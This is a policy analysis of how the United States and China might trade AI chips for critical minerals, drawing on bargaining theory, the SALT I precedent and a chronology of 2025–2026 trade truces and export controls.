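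*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) takes up the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that a country's dependence on a trading partner is determined by how well it could find other buyers and sellers if the relationship ended. Stopping trade hurts both sides. China's greater exposure gives Washington leverage only if the disruption leaves the United States with better alternatives, and many of those alternatives are in other countries.

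### Whose chokepoints are they?

Several of the chokepoints that people call American are in the hands of allies.

| Chokepoint | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Software for designing chips | United States (96% of the market) |
| Basic circuit designs that other companies license | United States (52%), Britain (43%) |
| The most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands |
| Manufacturing of the best AI chips | Mainly Taiwan |
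| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly South Korea |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for printing circuits | Mainly Japan |

The market shares come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. The British share belongs to Arm, which has a Japanese owner. Goujon and colleagues report that TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than Huawei's current generation is more than 11 times Huawei and SMIC's capacity for that generation. Much of the American lead in compute is therefore access to Taiwanese factories.

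Liu and Turobov (2026) stress in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give a government control. The report lists 137 kinds of position in the AI supply chain. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine of them, but only one involves work on Swiss territory. Vietnam hosts four, while its own companies hold one.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States require a licence for goods that foreign companies make using American software or tools. This gives it some power over TSMC and South Korean memory makers. But those companies also want to sell to China, and their governments have their own relations with Beijing. BRG's *When the Chips Are Down* notes that allies don't always follow when Washington asks for tighter controls, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists uneven enforcement among allies as one of the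 main weaknesses of the current system.

Taiwan has the most at stake. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on AI could strengthen Taiwan's "silicon shield", the idea that the United States will help protect Taiwan because it needs its chips. A deal that gave China more of those chips could make Taiwan's government uneasy, particularly if Washington hadn't consulted it.

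The allies' role also limits what the United States can offer China. Washington can approve sales of Nvidia's H200 by itself, but it would need Dutch approval to offer the most advanced lithography machines and South Korea's cooperation to offer a steady supply of high-bandwidth memory. Those two inputs would help China most in making its own AI chips.

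## Why might a split lead make a bargain easier, and what stands in the way?

The United States and China are short of different AI inputs, so in theory both could gain from a trade. The bargain could fail if either government minds the other's gains too much, cheats, or stops needing what the other sells. A government can also use threats to get a one-sided deal. The nuclear arms agreement of 1972 suggests that rivals can agree to balance different strengths against each other for a few years, but that unequal limits are hard to justify at home.

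### Two concessions in one package

Issue linkage means settling two or more issues in one bargain, so that a country's gain on one makes up for its loss on another. Suppose the United States could let China buy a steady supply of AI chips, and China could guarantee a steady supply of refined minerals. To use invented numbers, say each concession leaves the country that makes it 3 points worse off and the other 5 points better off. Neither country would make its concession alone, because it would lose 3 points and get nothing back. If they make both concessions together, each loses 3 points and gains 5, for a net gain of 2.

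Tollison and Willett (1979) worked out the theory of deals that link separate issues in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. Willett (1980), in *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations*, summarises the main point, which is that when one country can't simply pay the other, they may reach more agreements by linking issues on which their gains and losses offset each other. Such payments are hard to arrange between rivals. Congress would be very unlikely to approve a cash payment to Beijing, but it might accept a trade.

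A split lead makes each concession more likely to be worth more to the receiver than to the giver. In the section on replacing one input with another, invented country A had 7 units of compute and 1 of industrial capacity, and invented country B had 1.5 and 3. If A gives B 2 units of compute in return for 1 unit of industrial goods that do the same job as the capacity, A's AI power, measured by the geometric mean, rises from 2.65 to 3.16, and B's rises from 2.12 to 2.65. Both gain about 0.52, although the total amount of each input hasn't changed.

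The gain exists only because the inputs are hard to substitute for each other. With the simple average, which treats them as perfect substitutes, A would lose exactly what B gained.

Linking issues can also help each government find out what the other wants. In talks about one issue, each has good reason to exaggerate how much it cares. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, points out that countries negotiating over several issues often admit that they care less about one than another. For example, Beijing might deny that it needs American chips but offer more for them than for anything else under discussion.

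Some evidence for the theory comes from the European Union. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, interviewed representatives of member states and found that governments bargained more cooperatively when they cared about different issues in the package, even if they wanted opposite things on every issue. But EU members bargain with each other constantly and share courts, so they have much less to fear from a broken promise than the United States and China do.

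#### When another issue makes things worse

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, shows that adding issues to a negotiation can create room for a deal, destroy it, or let the stronger side take more. Suppose Washington adds a demand that would leave Beijing worse off by 6 and the United States better off by 4. Beijing's gain of 2 becomes a loss of 4, so it rejects the whole package, including the part that both governments wanted.

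Larger packages also take longer to negotiate and are harder to understand. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that early writers on linkage warned about these problems. A trade involving two inputs may therefore be easier to negotiate than one involving seven.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

In the example, each government cares only about its own gain. Rivals usually also care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with each other. Suppose each government subtracts k times its rival's gain from its own. A government ignores its rival's gain if k is 0 and counts it as an equal loss if k is 1.

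The even bargain gives each government a score of 2 − 2k, which is positive for any k below 1. So both could accept it even if each minded the other's gain nearly as much as it valued its own. At k = 1, neither government gains anything from the bargain, as in a race with one measure.

A bargain fails much more easily when the gains are uneven. Suppose the chips are worth 7 to China and the minerals only 4 to the United States, and each side still loses 3 by making its concession. China gains 4 and the United States gains 1. The United States' score is its own gain minus k times China's gain, or 1 − 4k, so it refuses the deal once k is above 0.25.

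The political scientist Joseph Grieco uses a slightly different formula for relative gains, according to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes. He subtracts k times the gap between the two gains, rather than k times the rival's whole gain. The even bargain is then acceptable at any k because it has no gap, but the United States refuses the uneven one once k is above a third. Under either formula, a modest amount of rivalry is enough to block a lopsided deal.

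#### Changing the price

The usual answer to unequal gains is to change the terms of the trade until the gains are closer. If country A had given B only 1 unit of compute for one unit of industrial goods, A would have gained 0.82 and B 0.11. At 2 units of compute, the gains are almost equal.

Fearon (1998) argues more generally, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, that relative gains block a deal only if the two states can't divide the benefits without changing the balance of power, and neither can promise not to use its new strength against the other later. He thinks people who blame relative gains for failed deals rarely explain why the states couldn't have divided the benefits differently. In the trade disputes he reviews between the United States, Europe and Japan, he finds little evidence that governments feared future threats, and says they mostly wanted better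 terms.

This reply is weaker for AI. Washington first imposed chip controls mainly in response to military uses, so it does fear that China will use its gains against the United States. Nobody can say exactly how much power a shipment of chips adds, so the two governments can't easily check whether a division is even. Academics also disagree about how much relative gains matter in general. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco accuses Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoid the problem, and argues that Powell's model leaves out other reasons states worry about relative gains.

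#### What if they disagree about which input matters?

A split lead could allow a trade even between governments that care only about the gap between them, but only if they value the inputs differently. Suppose Washington thinks a unit of compute adds as much power as one unit of minerals, while Beijing thinks it adds as much as two. If China pays 1.5 units of minerals for each unit of compute, each government believes it has gained on the other. If both think a unit of compute is worth two units of minerals, no price will satisfy them both.

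Uncertainty about who is ahead makes a bargain easier only if each government values what it lacks more than its rival does. Washington's behaviour doesn't fit this well. It has spent four years treating advanced chips as the most important input, which suggests it would want large concessions in exchange for them.

### Will both sides deliver?

No court can make either government keep its side of a bargain. The table shows what each would gain in a year, with the American result first.

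| | China delivers | China doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **United States delivers** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **United States doesn't deliver** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Whatever China does, the United States is better off that year if it doesn't deliver, and the same is true for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

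Repeating the trade can solve the problem. Suppose that if either side cheats, the other ends the bargain for good. A government that cheats gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while an honest one gets 2 every year. Which is better depends on the government's discount factor, δ, which is the value it places on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Getting 2 every year is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total, so honesty is at least as good as cheating if δ is 0.6 or more. For example, honesty is worth 20 if δ is 0.9, but only 4 if δ is 0.5, which is less than the 5 from cheating.

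#### How fast must the other side notice?

The threshold of 0.6 assumes that the victim finds out within a year. Fearon's model allows for slower detection. A bargain holds if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]

Here r is the rate at which a government discounts the future, and Δ is the time it takes the other side to detect cheating and respond. The yearly gain from cheating is a, the yearly gain from honest trade is z, and c is what each side loses per year when cooperation ends. In the example, a is 5, z is 2 and c is 0. Cheating is then worthwhile only if it goes unanswered for almost five years when the discount factor is 0.9, or for a little under a year and a half when it is 0.7.

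This suggests two ways to make a bargain safer. One is to make deliveries easy to check. A missing shipment of chips is obvious, but slow handling of mineral licences may be cheating or ordinary delay. The other is to make a breakdown worse for both sides. If a breakdown left each side 1 worse off every year than before the deal, the threshold for honesty would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

Delivering in instalments also helps. If the whole trade happened at once, a government that cheated would have no future deliveries to lose, so even a very patient one would be tempted to cheat.

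An uneven price makes a deal harder to keep as well as harder to sign. Fearon finds that when two sides are equally powerful, an even deal is easier to enforce, because the side with the worse terms in an uneven deal has less to lose by breaking it. In the uneven bargain, the United States could take minerals worth 4 without delivering its chips and would then give up only 1 a year. It would need a discount factor of at least 0.75 to keep the deal, while China would need only 0.43.

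Linking more issues can make up for this. *Linkage Politics* extends the repeated prisoner's dilemma to cases where cheating on one issue brings punishment on another. Suppose two governments with a discount factor of 0.7 have one agreement in which honesty brings 2 a year and cheating brings 5 once, and another in which honesty brings 1 a year and cheating brings 4 once. The second would collapse on its own, because honesty is worth only 3.3 in total, less than the 4 from cheating. If cheating on either ends both, honesty is worth 10 and cheating on both brings 9, so both agreements hold. But a quarrel over one can now destroy the other.

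#### Why patience can delay a deal

Patient governments are better at keeping agreements, but Fearon argues that they may take longer to reach them. If a deal will last for decades, even small differences in its terms are worth bargaining hard over.

He models this as a contest in which two governments each hold out for their preferred version of a deal. In one of his examples, each side loses five times the value of the disputed prize for every year without a deal. If they discount the future by 10% a year, they take a year on average to agree, and they agree within that year in about 63% of cases. By the same formula, the average wait is two years if the discount rate is 5%. If each side's yearly loss only equals the value of the prize, the average wait is five years even at 10%. These are the slowest outcomes his model allows, and governments that can offer compromises may agree sooner.

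The early nuclear arms race seems to fit this pattern. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely. He took this as a reason to hold out, although he knew the arms race was expensive. Washington and Beijing could both reason the same way about AI if each expects the other to become more desperate.

Fearon also warns against reading too much into past negotiations in which nobody worried about cheating. Governments rarely negotiate seriously over a promise they can't check, so the cases where cheating is the greatest worry seldom lead to negotiations. In the 1950s, for instance, the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, and it did little serious bargaining with the United States over arms. In 1963 the two countries agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where each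 could easily detect the other's explosions.

### What if one side stops needing the other?

A bargain between countries with different shortages lasts only as long as the shortages do. If China learned to make enough good chips, it would have no reason to keep trading minerals for American chips. The United States could likewise stop needing Chinese minerals.

Suppose there is some chance each year that this happens and the bargain ends. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 then has to multiply 0.9 by the chance that the bargain survives the year. Honesty is still in its interest if the result is at least 0.6, so the yearly chance of the bargain ending can be at most one third. At one third, the bargain would last three years on average.

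Neither shortage seems likely to disappear that fast, because Chinese chip output is growing slowly and new mines take a long time to open. But a bargain could end for other reasons, such as a war, a new president, or an advance in AI that makes the trade irrelevant. If these other causes together have a 20% chance of ending it each year, the chance that one side stops needing the other can be no more than about one in six.

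A shortage may also ease gradually. If American chips were worth 5 to China at first and their value fell by 10% a year, they would be worth less than 3 after five years, and China would no longer gain from the trade. It would have a reason to cheat somewhat before then, once the remaining gains were too small to be worth protecting.

The bargain would be harder to sustain if both sides knew exactly when it would end. In the last year there would be no future trade to lose, so both would cheat. Knowing this, they would have no reason to be honest the year before, and so on back to the start. Fearon doesn't take this problem very seriously, because it can go away if the two sides are even slightly unsure of the date.

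Both governments are trying to end their dependence on the other, and a trade might not stop them. Washington could use a few years of secure mineral supplies to build its own refineries, and Beijing could use American chips while Huawei improves its own. The two governments could agree for only a few years at a time and adjust the terms at each renewal. A short agreement could also be easier to reach. In Fearon's model, states settle faster when the gains from cooperation won't last long, because holding out uses up much of the benefit.

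### Linkage as a threat

Instead of offering something the other side wants, a government can link two issues by threatening harm on one unless it gets its way on the other. Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) distinguishes mutual linkage from coerced linkage and from linkage brought about by threats. Tollison and Willett thought most of the well-known linkage proposals of their day were attempts by countries to use their strength on one issue to get more on others.

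Suppose the United States threatens to cut off something China already buys unless China makes the mineral concession. China would lose 4 from the cutoff and 3 from the concession, so it gives in if it believes the threat. The United States gains 5 and gives nothing in return. The two countries together still gain 2, but China is worse off than before the threat.

*Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) describes how President Richard Nixon did something like this to Japan. Between 1969 and 1972, Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States, and he succeeded by linking the limits to returning Okinawa to Japan, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. His economic advisers and the State Department had opposed seeking the limits. Textiles from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to American manufacturers, and the United States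 had similar leverage, but Nixon refused to link trade with security in those cases.

Musgrave argues that the United States could treat its Cold War allies this way because they depended on it for protection, which made its offers close to ultimatums. China doesn't depend on the United States for protection and can respond with threats of its own. The split lead therefore makes each country harder to coerce, but it doesn't prevent a damaging standoff in which both carry out their threats.

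A split lead can also make the end of a standoff look like a successful trade. Suppose each country imposes a restriction that sets its rival back 5 points and itself 1. Each ends up 6 points worse off. If they agree to lift the restrictions, each can announce a gain of 6 points, though both are only back where they started. To tell whether a bargain created anything new, one has to compare it with the situation before either side made threats.

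Stein notes that a threat's credibility also depends on whether the action can be reversed. A government can lift an export ban, but its rival may doubt that it will. China, for example, may doubt that the United States would lift its chip controls.

### Who pays at home?

A country can gain from a trade while some of its companies lose. If Washington allowed more chip sales to China, Nvidia would profit, but Huawei would face more competition. If Beijing guaranteed cheap minerals, American manufacturers would benefit, but new American mines would struggle to find customers. Willett warns against treating a nation as a single rational actor, partly because small groups of producers organise more easily than the many people who would gain from open trade.

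Combining issues in one package can sometimes overcome this kind of opposition. Musgrave models a president who needs the consent of both Congress and a foreign government. In one case, Congress would block a change on one issue and the foreign government would block a change on another. When the president combines the two changes, Congress and the foreign government each lose on one issue but gain more on the other, so both accept. In this example, where positions on each issue run from 0 to 1, the package reduces the distance between policy and each side's preferred outcome from 0.79 to 0.71.

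Trading concessions on one issue for gains on another works only if the same people care about both. A senator who worries about Chinese military power may not think cheaper magnets make up for selling China more chips, even if the United States gains overall.

### SALT I: unlike forces in one agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. The Soviet Union had more missile launchers, while the United States had more warheads and bombers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022), the United States had concentrated on putting several warheads on each missile and aiming them at separate targets. Counting only launchers therefore made the United States look weaker than it was.

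President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on May 26, 1972. One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It prohibited new silos for land-based missiles, but let both countries add submarine launchers if they dismantled older ones. The table combines the starting levels from Aerospace Corporation (2021) with the limits in the text of the agreement, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972). The last row comes from American briefing notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), and assumes that the United States would have added no submarines.

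| Submarine missiles | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Most launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| Possible launchers after five years with no agreement | 656 | More than 1,000 |

The United States accepted lower limits partly because it expected to fall further behind. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year, while the next American type of submarine could not be ready before 1978 or 1979. Without an agreement, the Soviet lead in submarine launchers could have grown from 84 to over 340. Under the agreement, it could reach 240 if both countries built up to their limits.

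Critics and defenders used different baselines. According to National Institute for Public Policy (2022), defenders compared the agreement with the forces they expected in five years without one, rather than with the forces that existed when the talks began. Their forecast may also have been too high, since they had a reason to make the alternative look bad. Even according to the briefing notes, Moscow might not have planned to build more land-based missiles.

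The agreement didn't limit the main American advantages. It left bombers for a later treaty, according to *SALT Treaties*, and it allowed both countries to put more warheads on the missiles they already had, so the United States could accept more Soviet launchers without giving up its lead in warheads. But the Soviet Union reduced that lead from the mid-1970s by putting multiple warheads on its own missiles, many of which were larger than the American ones. This is a case of fading leverage, since the launcher limits stayed the same while the American advantage that had offset them shrank.

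Fearon finds that in Cold War arms talks, cheating was a smaller obstacle than agreeing on which missiles to count and how many each side could have. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos and submarines with satellites, and each agreed not to interfere with the other's checks.

SALT I supports only part of the case for trading AI inputs. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted different limits because their forces were different. But neither gave the other any missiles, whereas an American sale of AI chips would directly strengthen China. The two governments also owned the weapons they limited, while private companies own most of the chips.

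### The demand for equal numbers

The unequal limits caused trouble in Congress. Senator Henry Jackson wanted any later treaty to give the two countries equal numbers, and Congress added his amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement. President Nixon's administration eventually supported the amendment, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*, an article from the time. Congress also committed itself to a strong programme of weapons research. The resolution became law on September 30, 1972 (*Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement*, 1973).

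There was a practical argument for Jackson's demand, since launchers are easy to count and hard to hide, while an advantage in technology may not last. But equal numbers of launchers wouldn't have meant equal forces in 1972, because the United States would have kept its extra warheads and bombers. The Soviet Union could have objected that it was giving up its main advantage for nothing.

Equality still became the American goal. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* lists equal numbers of missiles and bombers among the main American aims for the next round of talks. The Soviet negotiators also wanted to count American weapons based near their territory, which again raised the question of which weapons to include. The resulting 1979 treaty set equal ceilings, but critics in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979) said it only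 appeared equal and still failed Jackson's test. The United States never ratified it.

The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, gave both countries the same limit of two missile-defence sites with 100 launchers each. It had no end date, while the unequal Interim Agreement ran for only five years. This is weak evidence because it comes from one pair of treaties, but it fits Fearon's finding that evenly balanced deals are easier to maintain.

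Critics could make the same complaint about an AI bargain that they made about SALT I. There is no agreed way to weigh chips, magnets and factories against one another, so critics in either country could point to the input on which their side did worse and call the whole deal unequal.

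## What have the two governments traded so far?

The United States and China have mostly agreed to lift or suspend restrictions they had imposed on each other since early 2025. Washington also offered something new, access to Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing let only a small number into mainland China. The truce runs until January 10, 2027, and both governments have added restrictions since it took effect.

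### Rare earths and tariffs in spring 2025

In April 2025, soon after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exporters had to stop shipping until officials approved their applications, so Beijing could slow or speed up the trade as it liked. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

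By May 2025, tariffs had risen to 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones. That month in Geneva, the two governments agreed to cut both by 115 percentage points for 90 days. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called their joint statement the first on trade in many years. Both governments cut their tariffs, but China was slow to issue rare-earth licences, and Washington accused it of breaking the agreement.

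The United States then restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. In London in June, China agreed to speed up the licences and the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions, so neither country gained anything it hadn't had in March. The United States lifted the restrictions within weeks.

The episode may still have changed how each government saw its own strength. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, an exchange among China specialists that autumn, thought Beijing had convinced Washington, incorrectly, that China had all the leverage. Another thought the Trump administration was becoming less willing to expand its chip controls because it feared losing rare-earth licences.

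### The H20 and a share of the revenue

In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Nvidia could not deliver about $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and said it could lose $8 billion in the next.

The administration reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the chips in its magnet deal with China, so this was close to a trade of American compute for Chinese minerals. But before the spring, China could already buy H20s and American chip-design software, and American companies could buy magnets without a licence.

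In August, Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. Very little revenue followed. China's internet regulator told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, and Beijing accused Nvidia of breaking Chinese antitrust law. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025, 15% of which is less than $8 million.

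The two governments also reached an outline agreement in September under which ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, would sell a majority share of TikTok's American business. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China's side of the deal as "the promise of things that won't happen", according to ChinaFile. Much of the next deal could be described the same way.

### China's 0.1% rule

At the end of September, Washington extended its export restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by companies already on its restricted lists, which added thousands of subsidiaries. On October 9, Beijing announced much broader controls of its own.

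The most ambitious part covered goods made in other countries. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. For example, $10 of Chinese rare earths in a $10,000 machine would trigger this requirement, even if a German company was selling the machine to an American one. Chinese officials would review applications for use in advanced chips case by case, which could have affected TSMC and the South Korean memory makers.

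China had borrowed this approach from the American foreign direct product rule, which also covers goods made abroad. Beijing would have had trouble checking the rare-earth content of products worldwide, but companies that depend on Chinese materials might have complied anyway, for fear of losing their supply if caught. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff. The rule for foreign goods was due to start in December but never took effect.

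### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, and agreed to de-escalate. The table lists the deal's main terms, as given in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

| Subject | China agreed to | The United States agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the October rules and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspend the 50% ownership rule for a year |
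| Tariffs | Suspend the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025 | Cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and keep higher ones suspended until November 10, 2026 |
| Shipping | Remove its retaliatory measures and sanctions | Suspend its measures against Chinese shipping for a year |
| American chip companies | End its antitrust and other investigations | – |
| Farm goods | Buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years | – |
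| Fentanyl | Restrict exports of chemicals used to make the drug | The tariff cut above |

China also agreed to let the Chinese factories of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia resume exports of older chips. AI chips don't appear among the American concessions. According to Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025), Beijing presented the core of the deal as China pausing its rare-earth controls in return for the United States rolling back its rule on Chinese companies. The controls and the rule were both less than five weeks old.

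China's mineral concession may have been smaller than the White House suggested. The White House said the general licences meant the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023. A general licence lets a company ship repeatedly without applying each time, but Beijing can withdraw it, and the licensing system remains in place. China's Commerce Ministry said the pause in the October rules would last one year, according to Supply Chain Dive.

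### The H200: permission without many sales

After the Busan meeting, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and Washington changed its licensing policy in January 2026. It approved about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips according to Fudan University, or up to 100,000 according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

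Under this offer, ten companies could have bought between 750,000 and 1 million H200 chips. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same computing speed, so the chips would have provided about half as much compute as China had in total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. That was also about as much as Huawei was expected to produce in 2026.

China took very few of Nvidia's H200 chips at first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing was approving imports case by case, and James reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.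 Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run them, although the mainland has plenty.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figures. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter to October 25, which would cover fewer than 100,000 H200s if each costs about $25,000. Earlier sales can't explain the difference, since exports were still minimal in July. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips as sold, or the reported stock may be much too high.

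Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced in November that the company had stopped these shipments. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, had resigned the week before. Beijing's import limits are an obvious possible reason, but Kress didn't confirm that or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 with less leverage on tariffs, because the Supreme Court had struck down a core part of his tariff system. According to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the two sides appeared to have settled how he would restore the tariffs on China.

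The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit mostly lists Chinese purchases. China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of farm goods a year until 2028, in addition to the soybeans it had promised in Busan. It also reopened its market to American beef and some poultry. The two governments set up a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which covers goods that neither considers sensitive.

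On minerals, China promised only to "address" American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about its limits on selling equipment for processing rare earths. American officials were raising these shortages half a year after Busan, which suggests that the general licences from that meeting had not worked as the White House described.

It is less clear what China got in return. Fortune (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry announced tariff cuts by both countries, while the White House text did not mention tariffs. China also said it hoped the United States would keep to the tariff levels of October 2025, according to NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). By one analysis, those tariffs averaged 39%.

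The American accounts of the chip talks were confused too. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls weren't a major topic. Trump first said the subject "didn't come up", then said it did, according to Fudan University. He added that China hadn't approved purchases of the H200 "because they chose not to".

Most of the farm purchases would restore trade lost in the tariff war. American farm exports to China fell by 65.7% to $8.4 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *China commits to buy at least $17B in US agro products annually* (2026), so they must have been about $24.5 billion in 2024. If soybeans cost $400 a tonne, 25 million tonnes would add $10 billion to the $17 billion pledge, for a total of $27 billion, only about 10% more than in 2024.

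In August, Beijing tightened export controls on drone parts going to the United States and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list. The Commerce Ministry described these steps as a response to new measures by two American agencies (Global Times, *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained*, 2026).

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a two-month extension of the truce, from November 10 to January 10, 2027. The governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. China will buy American coal in 2027 and 2028, equal to about 2% of its coal imports, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). China had also resumed buying American soybeans on a large scale. But MercoPress' *Trump and Xi end the state visit with the trade truce extended* (2026) reports no progress on rare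 earths or chip controls, and says the two sides had agreed to the extension before the leaders met.

Less than a month later, Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry objected strongly, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### The remote-access rule

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, the same day the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. The rule is meant to stop those companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on buying chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

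The rule works through the sale of the chips instead of the rental contract, so the exporter is the one that needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster explains the main details:

- Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.
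- Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several linked sites.
- The rule also covers later changes in use. A company that bought chips for local customers may need a licence before it rents them to a Chinese one.
- Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

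The limit is very low for frontier AI. OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times that much compute at the end of 2025. But a smaller Chinese company could rent a few hundred chips, enough to run a modest service.

The separate licence requirement for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil exempts American companies operating there, but exporters have to report the sales. The rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027, and the government can revise it afterwards.

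#### How Beijing responded

Beijing objected two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Its Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two governments' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport.

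Whether the rule broke the truce depends on what the truce covered. In the published American terms, Washington promised to suspend one particular export rule, but not to stop writing others. Likewise, the measures China suspended in Busan didn't include its controls on drone parts. So each government could claim to be keeping its written promises while giving the other reason to feel cheated.

Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the economic talks with China. The Treasury's role may mean that the administration wants a new restriction it can offer to soften in January, or only that the Treasury has gained influence over chip policy. The end of the comment period and the deadline for existing data centres both fall after the truce is due to expire, which leaves time for a deal over the rule.

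#### What comes next

The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour and didn't settle the disputes over chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, six days earlier. A consultant told Ng that both sides may prefer to build trust by starting with farm goods, which are easier to agree on.

Trump said on December 5 that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The summit falls less than four weeks before the truce expires. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, told Ganglani that the main issue is what it would take to extend the "ceasefire" beyond January, and that the leaders might negotiate up to the deadline.

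### A swap of strengths or a ceasefire?

These deals could be an exchange of American technology for Chinese minerals, with each country selling what the other lacks, or the two countries may only have agreed to stop hurting each other. Comparing each concession with the position in January 2025, before the latest round of threats, helps show which reading is right.

| Concession | Made by | Compared with January 2025 |
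|---|---|---|
| Suspending the October 2025 rare-earth rules | China | Back to where things stood |
| Speeding up licences under the April 2025 rules | China | Still worse for American buyers |
| General licences for gallium and germanium | China | Better, if they work as Washington described |
| Soybeans and other farm goods | China | Close to the 2024 level |
| Boeing aircraft and coal | China | New orders, but with little bearing on AI |
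| Lifting the limits on chip-design software | United States | Back to where things stood |
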